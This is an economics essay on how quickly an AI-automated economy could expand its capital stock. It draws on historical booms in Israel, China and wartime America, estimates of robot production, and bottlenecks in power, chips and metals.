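In late 1989 the Soviet Union lifted its restrictions on Jewish emigration. By 1997 more than 710,000 people had moved to Israel, increasing its working-age population by 15%. More than half of that increase came in 1990 and 1991. Because nothing in the Israeli economy had caused this immigration, Cohen and Hsieh (2000) used it to test growth theory in *Macroeconomic and Labor Market Impact of Russian Immigration in Israel*.

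In theory, when more workers share the same machines, wages should fall and the return on capital should rise. Investors then build until capital per worker is back to normal. Israel followed this pattern. The return on capital rose sharply until 1992 and was back at its 1989 level by 1997. Yearly investment in machinery and equipment rose from 11% of the stock in 1989 to a peak of 19% in 1994. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, the rate Cohen and Hsieh assume for capital in general, the stock grew by about 1% in 1989 and 9% in 1994. Cohen and Hsieh don't report capital per worker directly, but judging by the return on capital, it took about seven years to recover.

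The wage evidence is less clear. Cohen and Hsieh find that wages adjusted for productivity fell by 20% between 1989 and 1991 and had fully recovered by 1997, but by their estimate productivity itself jumped by 14% and later fell by 11%. Before the adjustment, the wages of native Jewish men fell by only 5.3%, and about half of the later recovery in adjusted wages reflects the fall in measured productivity. Their model matches the size of the swings in wages and returns only when it includes the productivity changes as well as the immigration. The direction of the effects is more certain, because *The macroeconomic effects of immigration*, which uses a different model, also finds that immigration raised investment and imports, lowered real wages and mainly benefited owners of capital.

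A shortage of finance did little to hold Israel back, because foreigners supplied most of the money. The current-account deficit, roughly the amount by which a country spends more than it earns, grew by 8% of GDP between 1989 and 1996. Israelis could therefore buy machines abroad without consuming less at home. But the world as a whole cannot borrow or buy machinery from anyone else, so in a worldwide AI boom the extra investment would have to come out of consumption, or out of the additional output that AI got from existing machines.

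About 57,000 of the immigrants who arrived by 1993 had worked as engineers, while Israel had only 30,000 engineers in 1989. If they had all found engineering jobs, Israel would have come as close as any country has to the example of the car plant with free engineers. But most of the immigrants took low-skilled work, and by 1994 their old occupations were almost no help in predicting their new ones. The episode is therefore good evidence about how capital responds to more labour in general, but poor evidence about how it responds to a surge in cognitive labour. AI would not face a language barrier or have to look for a first job, but employers could still be slow to find uses for it.

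### China's investment boom

China had surplus farm labour on a far larger scale and paid for most of its investment from its own savings. By the mid-2000s it was investing over 40% of GDP a year, yet capital still earned a high return. Bai, Hsieh and Qian (2006), in *The Return to Capital in China*, asked whether the country was investing too much, which should have made returns very low. They found that the return on capital averaged 25% a year from 1978 to 1993, fell over the next five years, and then stayed at around 20%. Lewis's model similarly predicts that the return stays high for as long as there are new workers to operate new machines.

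Those figures give a rough estimate of how fast the capital stock grew. If half of all income goes to capital and a tenth of the stock wears out each year, a 20% return implies a capital-output ratio of about 1.7. Investing 40% of output then adds 24% to the stock each year, which leaves growth of 14% after subtracting wear. The true figure was probably a little lower. MERICS's *Is excessive domestic investment hurting China* (2020) suggests that several percentage points of the investment rate were really consumption, and at a rate of 35% the stock would have grown by 11% a year. By official statistics, output grew by close to 10% a year in the three decades after 1978, doubling about every seven years.

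The 40% savings rate used earlier in the AK formula therefore has a precedent in a very large economy. The 14% growth estimated here for China's capital stock is half of what the formula gives at an elasticity of 0.5, because the estimate implies that China gets less output per unit of capital and that its capital wears out faster.

Even so, China's capital has not fully caught up with its labour. MERICS put the country's capital per worker at only a quarter of Germany's, after four decades of heavy investment. That investment has also become less productive. Roach, in *China's Economic Ascendancy?*, describes a sharply rising capital-output ratio and a falling return on capital, though he still thinks China needs a long period of high investment.

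NBER's *The Return to Capital in China*, a summary of the 2006 research, lists low levels of education and training, backward technology and weak institutions as possible limits on the return on investment. AI could supply much of the missing expertise. It would help less with officials who direct money to the wrong projects, and it would not reduce the consumption that households give up when a country invests 40% of its output.

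### American war production

The fastest of the three industrial expansions took place in the United States during the Second World War. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, gives figures for several of the industries involved.

| Product | Starting level | Later level | Average time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6,086 in 1940 | 96,318 in 1944 | 12 months |
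| Machine tools | 110,000 in 1940 | 365,000 a year in August 1942 | 15 months |
| Aluminium capacity | 325 million pounds in 1939 | 2.3 billion pounds in 1943 | 17 months |

The mix of industries changed just as quickly. Transport equipment other than cars, which includes aircraft and ships, rose about ninefold as a share of manufacturing output, from 2.2% in 1941 to 20.7% in 1944. That makes it easier to believe that machinery's share of output could rise 16-fold, as it would have to in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

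In 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes over the course of the war. According to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the United States did not have the capacity to build them. It built almost twice that number in 1944 alone.

In Ilzetzki's plant records, the floor space of aircraft factories and the hours worked in them each grew about 2.5 times after January 1942, while the number of planes produced grew 3.5 times. By the end of 1942 the typical plant was running about 87 hours a week, compared with around 60 in peacetime. Managers also replaced nearly handmade production with production lines, sent more work to subcontractors and reduced absenteeism. The plants already working closest to their limits improved the most when orders rose. Much of that improvement came from redesigning and organising work, so abundant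 AI might have achieved it sooner.

Manufacturing as a whole did much worse. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) calculates that its productivity fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. Field mostly blames the sudden change in what factories had to make. *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2022) also describes plants that sometimes stood idle while firms hoarded scarce inputs. Better planning could reduce hoarding and idle time, but a car factory would still need new tools before it could make bombers.

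The economy also grew much more slowly than its war industries. *Postlude to War*, part of an official history, gives output of $96 billion in 1939 and $197 billion in 1944. Some of that increase was inflation, so real output did not quite double in five years. Part of the real growth came from putting idle people and plants back to work, since unemployment was still close to 15% in 1940. According to Field, private manufacturing capital grew by 3.9% a year from 1941 to 1948, and all private fixed capital by only 1.6%. Those rates exclude government-owned plants, and the government built $16 billion of new facilities during the war.

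War industries could grow so fast because other industries gave up materials, workers and factories. Car production, which had used 18% of the country's steel and 80% of its rubber, stopped in February 1942. So did the production of refrigerators and washing machines. Housing starts fell from 533,200 in 1941 to 114,600 in 1944. The stock of public assets such as roads, bridges and waterworks had grown by about 4% a year in the 1930s but hardly grew between 1941 and 1948. Government purchases rose from 9% of GDP to 44%. Most of that money bought weapons, and after the war firms scrapped most of the specialised machine tools that had made them.

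According to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945), the two main problems until 1944 were materials and facilities. By then the United States had so much of both that officials worried about surpluses, and the scarce resource was labour with particular skills in particular places. Labour was scarce even though the labour force was growing, from 54.5 million in 1940 to 64.6 million in 1945. AI with capable robots would have removed the labour shortages of 1944, but it would have done much less to relieve the earlier aluminium shortage, which ended only when the country had built enough smelters.

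### No precedent for doubling every year

No economy has sustained the doubling times of one to two years that the input-output calculations produce. China took about seven years per doubling. The American industries that doubled in 12 to 17 months kept up that pace for four years at most, while the rest of the economy had fewer resources.

This is weaker evidence against an industrial explosion than it seems, because the calculations assume that labour grows as fast as machinery, which it never could in the past. The American labour force grew by less than a fifth in five years of all-out mobilisation. If the stock of machines had doubled every year, most of them would soon have had nobody to run them, and investors would have stopped buying long before that. Past economies would therefore have grown slowly even if their industries had been physically able to double every year. In an automated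 economy, the industries that make machines could also make the robots and data centres needed to run those machines.

Past episodes are better evidence of how much people save and how quickly investors respond. In Israel, investment in equipment peaked about three years after immigration did, even though lenders were willing to lend and foreign machinery was for sale. Investors might respond faster to the much higher returns in the AK economy, but they would still need time to recognise the opportunity and place orders.

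None of the three countries reinvested as much as half of its output in productive capital for long. Lewis uses the Soviet Union to show how painful a rapid rise in saving can be. The country went from saving about 5% of its income, after depreciation, to probably 20%. Prices rose about 700% in a decade, and the attempt to make farmers bear the cost ended in organised violence. An automated economy would face an easier choice, because output could rise fast enough to pay for the investment without anyone consuming less than before.

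## Can AI work around a shortage of machines and hands?

AI would have helped only indirectly with the American labour shortages of 1944. It can tell a riveter where the next rivet goes, but a person or machine still has to drive it in. To get more manual work done, an economy with abundant cognitive labour has to use people's manual labour better or build robots. It can also look for ways to make the same goods with less machinery.

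### Directing human workers

Davidson and Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect physical production to change in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then runs robot factories that can build more robot factories, and finally controls very small machines. The first stage could come soon because it needs little new hardware. Workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and AI would advise them as they worked, coordinate large projects and redesign whole processes.

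Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage would increase physical output about tenfold. They multiply three rough numbers: 2 for bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, 3 for running every firm as well as the top firms, and 2 for office workers moving into manual jobs.

The last two numbers look too high. In Part 3 of his series on industrial growth, Binder estimates that only about a third of the productivity gap between factories comes from things AI could supply, such as management and research. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. Closing a third of a threefold gap would raise output by about 44%. Doubling the number of manual workers would add a little under 50% if they had to share the same machines, assuming that capital earns 40% of income and the elasticity of substitution is between 0.5 and 0.7.

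Those two corrections reduce the tenfold gain to about fourfold. It would be smaller still if the best-run firms also tend to have the best workers, because the first two numbers would then overlap. Even a fourfold gain would be an enormous change, but it depends on millions of people agreeing to have a machine watch and direct them all day.

### How fast robots could build robots

Once people are working as efficiently as they can, further growth in manual work would have to come from robots. The world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double. *The Industrial Explosion* gives two estimates of how quickly that stock could double if AI controlled robots as well as people control their bodies.

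American factories added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. By one estimate, if they made only new factories, they could double their capital in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The estimate leaves out the mines and power stations that supply them, which would also have to double. Still, it is more believable than the claim in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories can usually double capital within a few weeks to a few months.

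The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and did twice as much in each would earn $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. Doubling the number of robots within a year would mean paying for new factories almost at once, and building them in a hurry costs extra. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would also do the engineering cheaply.

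Another weakness of this second method is that it values the robot's work at today's wages, which are high because manual labour is scarce. As robots multiplied, an hour of their work would be worth less, and each new robot would take longer to pay for itself.

Davidson and Hadshar are unsure how long the first doublings would take. In their main text they estimate about a year, but in their appendix they conclude "a few years" after noting that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. The longer figure seems safer for the first few doublings because it has some precedent.

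Later doublings could be faster, because the growth rate of robots doubles if they become twice as easy to make. Data on how costs fall with experience in other industries suggest that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their cost halved. If it takes three doublings, a middle value, and each of the first three takes a year, the next three take 18 months in total and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, there would be infinitely many robots within six years, so it has to break down at some point.

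*The Industrial Explosion* puts the limit at doubling times of days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But the pattern might break down long before doubling times get that short. Solar panels got cheaper while using steel, glass and electricity from a much larger economy. A robot economy that doubled every few months would have to make all of those faster too. Davidson and Hadshar accept that one slowly improving type of equipment could hold back the rest.

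### What factories could deliver by 2030

Denain and Rivière (2026), two researchers at Epoch AI, give a more concrete estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They suppose that robots become able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027, so buyers want as many as anyone can make. They also assume that ordinary engineers and factory workers still run all production, without help from the new robots.

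Factory space would delay the expansion but not limit it for long. A new plant takes six to nine months to build in China at top speed, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Those plants would need about 40,000 people to build and up to 120,000 to run.

A harder problem is the reducer, a precision gear unit that sits between a motor and a joint and trades the motor's speed for force. Current output of the scarcest types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other buyers got any. Denain and Rivière think that suppliers could raise output 10- to 30-fold under such strong demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would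 require things to go unusually well. Robots with very dexterous hands might each need at least three times as many reducers, which would lower all of these estimates.

Making ten million robots a year would replace manual labour only slowly. If each robot replaced four full-time workers, as Binder assumes, a year's production would do the work of 40 million people. Supposing that two billion people do physical work, replacing them all would take 500 million robots, or 50 years of production at that rate. If production doubled every year from ten million, replacing them all would still take a little under six years, so manual labour would remain scarce well into the 2030s.

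Two things could shorten that timeline. Much physical work doesn't need a humanoid robot; a self-driving excavator, for example, replaces its operator. Robots would also help build robot factories, though Denain and Rivière expect this to speed up production only after the first few waves.

### Robots in 2026

Production of humanoid robots is still tiny but growing fast. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. If fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, compared with the 64,000 that doubling every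 six months would imply.

Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments, though. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide for the first half of the year, but also a Chinese industry alliance's figure of more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone.

Prices have fallen too. A humanoid cost about $100,000 in January 2025 (Todd, *How quickly could robots scale up?*, 2025). In the first half of 2026, the largest maker, AgiBot, took in close to $300 million and shipped 9,700 humanoids (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). That is at most about $31,000 per robot, though many robots sold today are small models. Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus (Binder).

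Todd suggests that the cost of robots might fall by 20% each time production doubles, as it did for solar power. Raising production a thousandfold would then cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $11,000. Estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40% per doubling, and at 5% the same robot would still cost $60,000.

The robots' abilities have improved less than one would expect from their numbers. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, and 19% worked as guides or in shops, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, or about 4,000 robots in total, compared with the roughly 570,000 robotic arms that industry makes each year. Eastmoney reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public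 in parks, shops and similar places.

Some humanoids work in factories. One AgiBot model works on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and in March a robot from the Chinese company Galbot passed its acceptance test on a line at the battery maker CATL, as 杨 describes. But in April Denain and Rivière judged that most humanoids couldn't do much useful work, and that buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing.

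Binder argues that robot hardware is already good enough and that the obstacle is control. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-fingered hooks. AI systems can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These examples are strong evidence that robots could do most manual jobs somehow, but weaker evidence that they could work at the speed of a car assembly line, because a remote operator handling plutonium can take all day. Binder's growth rates also don't predict when robots will be ready. He explained in a reply to a reader that he assumes somebody has already done the research needed to create AI and robot workers.

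### Getting more from each machine

Binder's first calculation, which gave a doubling time of about a year, assumed that robots replace workers but production methods stay as they were in 2017. Once robots are good enough, industry would no longer need to keep those methods, and Binder writes that letting them change makes the economy grow considerably faster. Part 3 of his series calculates how much faster, using only methods that exist or once existed.

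The simplest change is to stop building things for staff. A factory run by machines doesn't need an office block, a car park or a payroll department, and its lorries don't need cabs. Better management is another source of growth, but a small one. In a typical industry, the plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more from its inputs than the average plant. Binder estimates that AI could close a third of that gap, which comes to about 12%.

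A third change is to build cheaper buildings and machines that wear out sooner. Suppose one building costs 100 and lasts 30 years, while a flimsier one costs 80 and lasts 15. At an interest rate of 5%, interest and wear come to 8.3 a year for the solid building and 9.3 for the flimsy one, so the solid one is cheaper to own. If capital could earn 70% a year elsewhere, the solid building would cost 73 a year and the flimsy one 61. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine's thirtieth year of service matters little, because by then the machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock.

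Finally, firms could return to methods that use more labour and less machinery. For decades American manufacturers replaced expensive workers with equipment, so each unit of output now requires more capital. As a result, the fastest rate at which the economy could reproduce itself if labour were free has more than halved since 1947. If robots cost a twelfth as much as workers, a steel mill with 50 workers and simple equipment could be a better investment than one with five workers and far more machinery.

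Binder measured this effect in two ways. The first uses a CES function for each industry, with the usual estimates of how easily labour replaces capital. The second uses old input-output tables, from which a computer picks the best method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for 97 industries whose products have changed little enough to compare. The table below shows the results for plants running day and night, allowing for the fastest construction yet demonstrated.

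| Changes to the methods of 2017 | Yearly growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Nothing built for staff | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, plus better management, cheaper equipment and more labour (CES) | 1.28–1.41 | 6 months |
| Nothing built for staff, old methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Old methods for all 97 industries, nothing built for staff, better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 5 months |

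Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. He is most confident about the savings on offices and other facilities for staff. The effects of management, durability and replacing machines with labour depend on numbers he knows less well. He warns against taking the CES results too seriously, because the underlying estimates come from small differences in wages and he applies them to a collapse in the cost of labour. The upper figures for cheaper equipment rest on guesses by the AI model Claude, unsupported by data, about how far engineers could slim down each type of asset. The old tables are most reliable for goods that Binder can compare in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and less reliable for machinery, which he compares by inflation-adjusted value.

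The 12-month and 9-month rows are therefore fairly solid, given his other assumptions, but the 5-month row depends on several optimistic ones. Like his earlier rates, all three apply to an economy that has already rebuilt itself and reinvests everything.

When full automation first arrives, only longer operating hours and better management would get more out of existing machines. The other changes save capital only as firms build new plants. The old labour-intensive methods would also be little help at first, because they save machines by using more hands, and robots would be scarce too. A mill designed for 50 workers needs ten times as many robots as one designed for five.

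### Research that saves machinery

Inventors could also find new methods. If these steadily raised output per unit of capital, the AK economy's growth rate would keep rising.

American industry has done little to save capital since 1947. Researchers worked on saving labour because labour was expensive. There may therefore be easy ways to save capital that nobody has looked for, but there is little evidence of how fast such research could progress.

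AI that can replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. That is easy to believe for mathematics or software, where most of the work is thinking, but a faster press also has to be built and tested. If designing it takes one month, building a prototype takes two and testing it takes three, instant design would shorten the project from six months to five.

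AI could save more than that by simulating designs before anyone builds them, learning more from each test, and trying ten prototypes at once instead of one at a time. But the ten prototypes would have to come from the same machine shops that everyone else was waiting for. *The Industrial Explosion* accepts that some technologies may not advance faster until industry has begun to expand, because researchers will lack the physical facilities for experiments. Research into those technologies therefore can't relieve the initial shortage.

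Some industrial processes also have little room left for improvement. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, on how much better technology could speed up production, notes that the world's best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. That ratio has barely changed despite decades of effort. Getting closer to the minimum usually takes more elaborate equipment, so saving energy this way would require more capital. Titanium production is much further from its minimum, but manufacturers still use the same wasteful process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

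### Smaller and lighter machines

Part 4 finds far more room for improvement in how much material a machine contains. It describes a solar power system that engineers could build to reproduce quickly, with panels made of thin plastic film that last one year instead of 25. Including the factories that make it, the system could produce enough energy to copy itself in between ten days and a month. Most of the gain comes from using less material and accepting a shorter lifespan.

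The design isn't ready to build because it relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and on a battery catalyst that would have to last a year but that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. More thinking can't shorten a year-long durability test, although a faster test under harsher conditions might replace it.

Energy is also only one of the things an economy has to multiply. With current technology, the input-output tables give a maximum growth rate of 1.15 a year, before accounting for construction lags, which means doubling in about seven months. Making energy free raises the rate only to about 1.5, or doubling in about five and a half months, because machine tools, steel and similar industries then become the limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves open how far better technology could speed up the production of vehicles, robots and chips, which have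 longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics. In *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates*, Epoch AI calls for more work of this kind, with explicit assumptions about AI, but the solar design is the only public example it can think of. Nobody has published a comparable design for a machine shop that copies itself in weeks.

In Davidson and Hadshar's third stage, machines would get smaller. Small things are quicker to make, just as bacteria multiply faster than rats. An engineer who commented on Binder's series estimated that most industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size. By his rough calculation, a miniature machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks and, once there were enough copies, build full-size goods. He notes that ovens and electric motors don't follow this scaling rule.

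Molecular machines would still need energy. If they had to store power overnight or receive it from far away, this would slow them about as much as it slows the solar design. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore expects them to double in weeks as well, though several days might be possible if they could do everything on the spot. Some algae double in a couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or support a roof.

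### Would richer people want fewer things?

A shortage of machines would matter less if spending shifted from material goods to things like design and entertainment as people got richer. But most of the world is still short of physical goods, and better design can't replace the materials needed to build a house. Binder points out that even among the rich, cheap production could create new demands, such as for custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. Most of the work of developing a new medicine may be research, but patients still need a plant to make it and often a hospital to give it to them.

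The argument is stronger as a reason to expect faster investment. For example, an economy might have capital worth 300 and output of 100, of which households consume 80. If AI raises output from the same machines to 150 and households still consume four fifths of it, investment is 30, and after 5% depreciation the capital stock grows by 5% a year. If households are instead content with the same 80 of material goods, because AI also gives them excellent tutoring, films and medical advice, investment can rise to 70 and the capital stock grows by about 18% a year. A preference for such services over material goods would then speed up the building of machines, provided there was still demand for what the new machines made.

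## Do energy, minerals or chips run short first?

The companies behind AI are already building data centres about as fast as they can. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt of power, about what a large nuclear reactor supplies, costs $41 billion. He expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of such campuses by 2032. Together with early work on campuses that open later, this would cost $10.3 trillion over eight years, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. The American booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecommunications were all smaller relative to the economy.

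Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together invested about $97 billion in 2020. They are on course to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time is more than their operations bring in, so lenders have to supply part of the money. If lenders lost confidence, the investment boom could end before any physical input ran short. Even so, Goldman Sachs regards power as the biggest risk to the spending, according to *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026).

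Power equipment is a small part of the cost of a data-centre campus. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computers, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. Doubling the cost of that infrastructure would raise the total by 5%. Most developers would gladly pay that to open a year sooner, but often they can't because the equipment isn't available at any price.

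### What holds up a data centre

In its yearly *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. That is about twice what they used in 2025. Large AI sites, 93 in all, account for around 50 gigawatts of planned capacity, according to Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. That is roughly Britain's peak demand. In some of the main markets, the planned projects would together need more power than the current peak demand there, according to Eastmoney.

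The IEA attributes the delays to slow grid connections and to shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency doesn't expect developers to complete every project.

Grid connection is among the slowest steps. Before a power plant or data centre can join an American grid, the grid operator must study how it will affect power flows and what upgrades it requires. Operators mostly take applications in the order they arrive, so a valuable project can wait behind a much less important one. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the United States has enough energy and that the problem is getting connected to it. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

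Some developers try to avoid the grid by burning gas on site, but then they have to wait for gas turbines. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter about a special report the IEA published earlier in 2026, gives lead times of five years for gas turbines, two to three years for transformers and one to two years for high-end memory. Sites without a grid connection also need spare generators. Their developers have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

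Much of what developers announce never gets built. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power, but only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030. Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects that developers cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition.

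Still, according to satellite tracking by the IEA, the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months, a rate that doubles capacity in less than a year.

The forecasts are hard to reconcile. If the 183 gigawatts in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate ran at 70% of full power, they would use about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year. Extending the IEA's projection to 2032 at the same rate of growth gives about 1,300 terawatt-hours for all the world's data centres, old and new. Both can be right only if very little gets built outside the United States. Only a small share of on-site power projects are under construction, which suggests the IEA's figure is safer.

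### Queues and build times

As with transformers, the wait for a turbine is not the time it takes to make one. It depends on the backlog and on how much the makers produce:

waiting time = orders outstanding / yearly output

Long lead times show that demand has exceeded what factories produce, but they are weak evidence about how fast new factories could open. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Suppose turbine makers build 100 a year and have orders for 300, so a new customer waits three years. If customers then order 170 a year and output stays at 100, the wait grows by about eight months every year, even though each turbine takes no longer to build. If the makers doubled their output, the wait for a given backlog would halve.

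So far manufacturers have been slow to build those factories. They are likely to expand existing plants modestly and open few new ones, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. A turbine factory takes decades to pay for itself, so a manufacturer that suspects the boom will fade has good reason to let customers wait.

Caution is only part of the explanation. Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency* also points to the few foundries that can make the heat-resistant alloys, coatings and single-crystal blades for the hottest parts of a turbine. AI engineers might help these foundries scrap fewer blades, but a large increase in output would take more furnaces and moulds. Turbine blades are an example of the hidden bottleneck that Binder worried his tables might miss, because they are a tiny share of American output but a large gas power station can't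 run without them.

The grid queue has more to do with rules and paperwork. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, more than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large users are waiting for a connection worldwide. Up to 1,600 gigawatts of that could connect in the near term if operators used existing lines better and regulators allowed more flexible connections. These totals are rough, and many of the projects may never be built. Mills gives 2,600 gigawatts for generation and storage in the United States alone, so the two counts must define waiting differently.

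AI could do many of the connection studies almost at once, so this part of the shortage is due to a lack of cognitive labour. AI could do much less about local opposition to data centres.

### One sector or the whole economy

The AI boom is an expansion of one small sector. The IEA projects that data centres will double their electricity consumption by 2030 but still use only about 3% of the world's total. *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (IEA, 2026) forecasts that total demand will grow far more slowly than data centres' demand, by 3.6% in 2026. In an automated economy, Binder's figure of four to five years for the first doubling of energy output would mean growth of 15% to 19% a year. Every industry would then need more power at the same time, and none could get it by outbidding the rest.

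In that respect the AI boom makes rapid expansion look easier than it would be for a whole economy, but it also makes expansion look harder because people still do nearly all the building. Robots don't yet pull cable or wind transformers, and a manufacturer who adds a shift has to find workers for it. The shortages of 2026 are therefore a better guide to the first years of an automated boom, when robots would still be scarce and manufacturers unsure of demand, than to the speed it could eventually reach.

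### Could chips set the pace?

Memory and advanced chips are in short supply as well as power. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, developed over about six months, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. The IEA also finds that bottlenecks in advanced chip manufacturing have worsened. Even so, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026.

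That is possible because the supply of AI work does not depend only on the number of chips:

growth in AI work = growth in chips × growth in speed per chip × growth in work done per calculation

Suppose that each year the number of chips in use grows by 25%, chips get 30% faster, and better models do twice as much with each calculation. The supply of AI work then multiplies by 3.25 each year. Slow chip production therefore limits cognitive labour less than it first appears to, as long as models keep getting more efficient.

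Better models don't help in the same way with chips that read a sensor or switch the current in a motor. A robot needs about the same number of these chips however capable its AI is, so a shortage would hold back robot production. But most of them don't need the most advanced manufacturing. One reader of Binder's series argued that the most advanced lithography might be hard to expand quickly, while production of chips with larger features would be much easier to expand. So better software can do the most to increase the work done by the chips that are hardest to make.

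The industry would still struggle to double its most advanced chipmaking capacity every year. If a plant takes two years to build, capacity must quadruple in that time, so the industry would need three plants under construction for every one in operation, all dependent on machines from the same few suppliers. Chips could well hold back an automated economy during its first doublings, particularly if robots need much more computing than Binder assumes. In the present boom, however, the quoted lead time is one to two years for high-end memory and five years for gas turbines, so a builder who orders everything today would probably wait longest for power.

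### Metals

An economy that doubled every year or two would also need much more ore, and miners would use up the richest deposits first. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much this would raise the capital needed per tonne of metal. In the table below, today's amount is 1.

| Metal | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
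| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium and iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Iron is the most important mineral for building machines, and it barely gets harder to extract as the best ore runs out, because even poor ore contains about half as much iron as the best.

Copper is a bigger problem. The average ore mined in 1900 contained about 2% copper, and today it contains about 0.5%. When the copper content halves, a mine has to process twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would take roughly as much again. By then, ore would contain about 0.37% copper, and in an economy five times as large it would contain 0.25%.

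Extracting copper may take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy once its concentration in the rock falls below about 0.1%. At that point, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock and no longer form separate mineral grains that a mill can pick out.

None of this lowers the maximum growth rate much, because mining is only about 4% of the supply chain for new capital. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed five times as much capital, the rate at emergency use would fall only from 0.79 to 0.78 a year. Binder estimates a realistic reduction of about 0.02 for all metals together, and he thinks even that is too high because manufacturers would use less of any metal that became expensive.

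The speed of the expansion may be a bigger problem than the quality of the ore. The world mines about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, so another 800 million tonnes is 35 years of present output. Producing it in five years would require average annual output seven times today's. The maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already has that mining capacity.

The total supply of copper could also become a limit. By the same rule, an economy ten times as large would need about 7 billion more tonnes, while estimates of the copper in the ground, including undiscovered deposits, are 5 to 6 billion. But an economy that mainly builds machines wouldn't need to duplicate all the copper in use today, much of which is in houses. Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but weighs half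 as much. Expensive copper would therefore make engineering more difficult long before it stopped growth.

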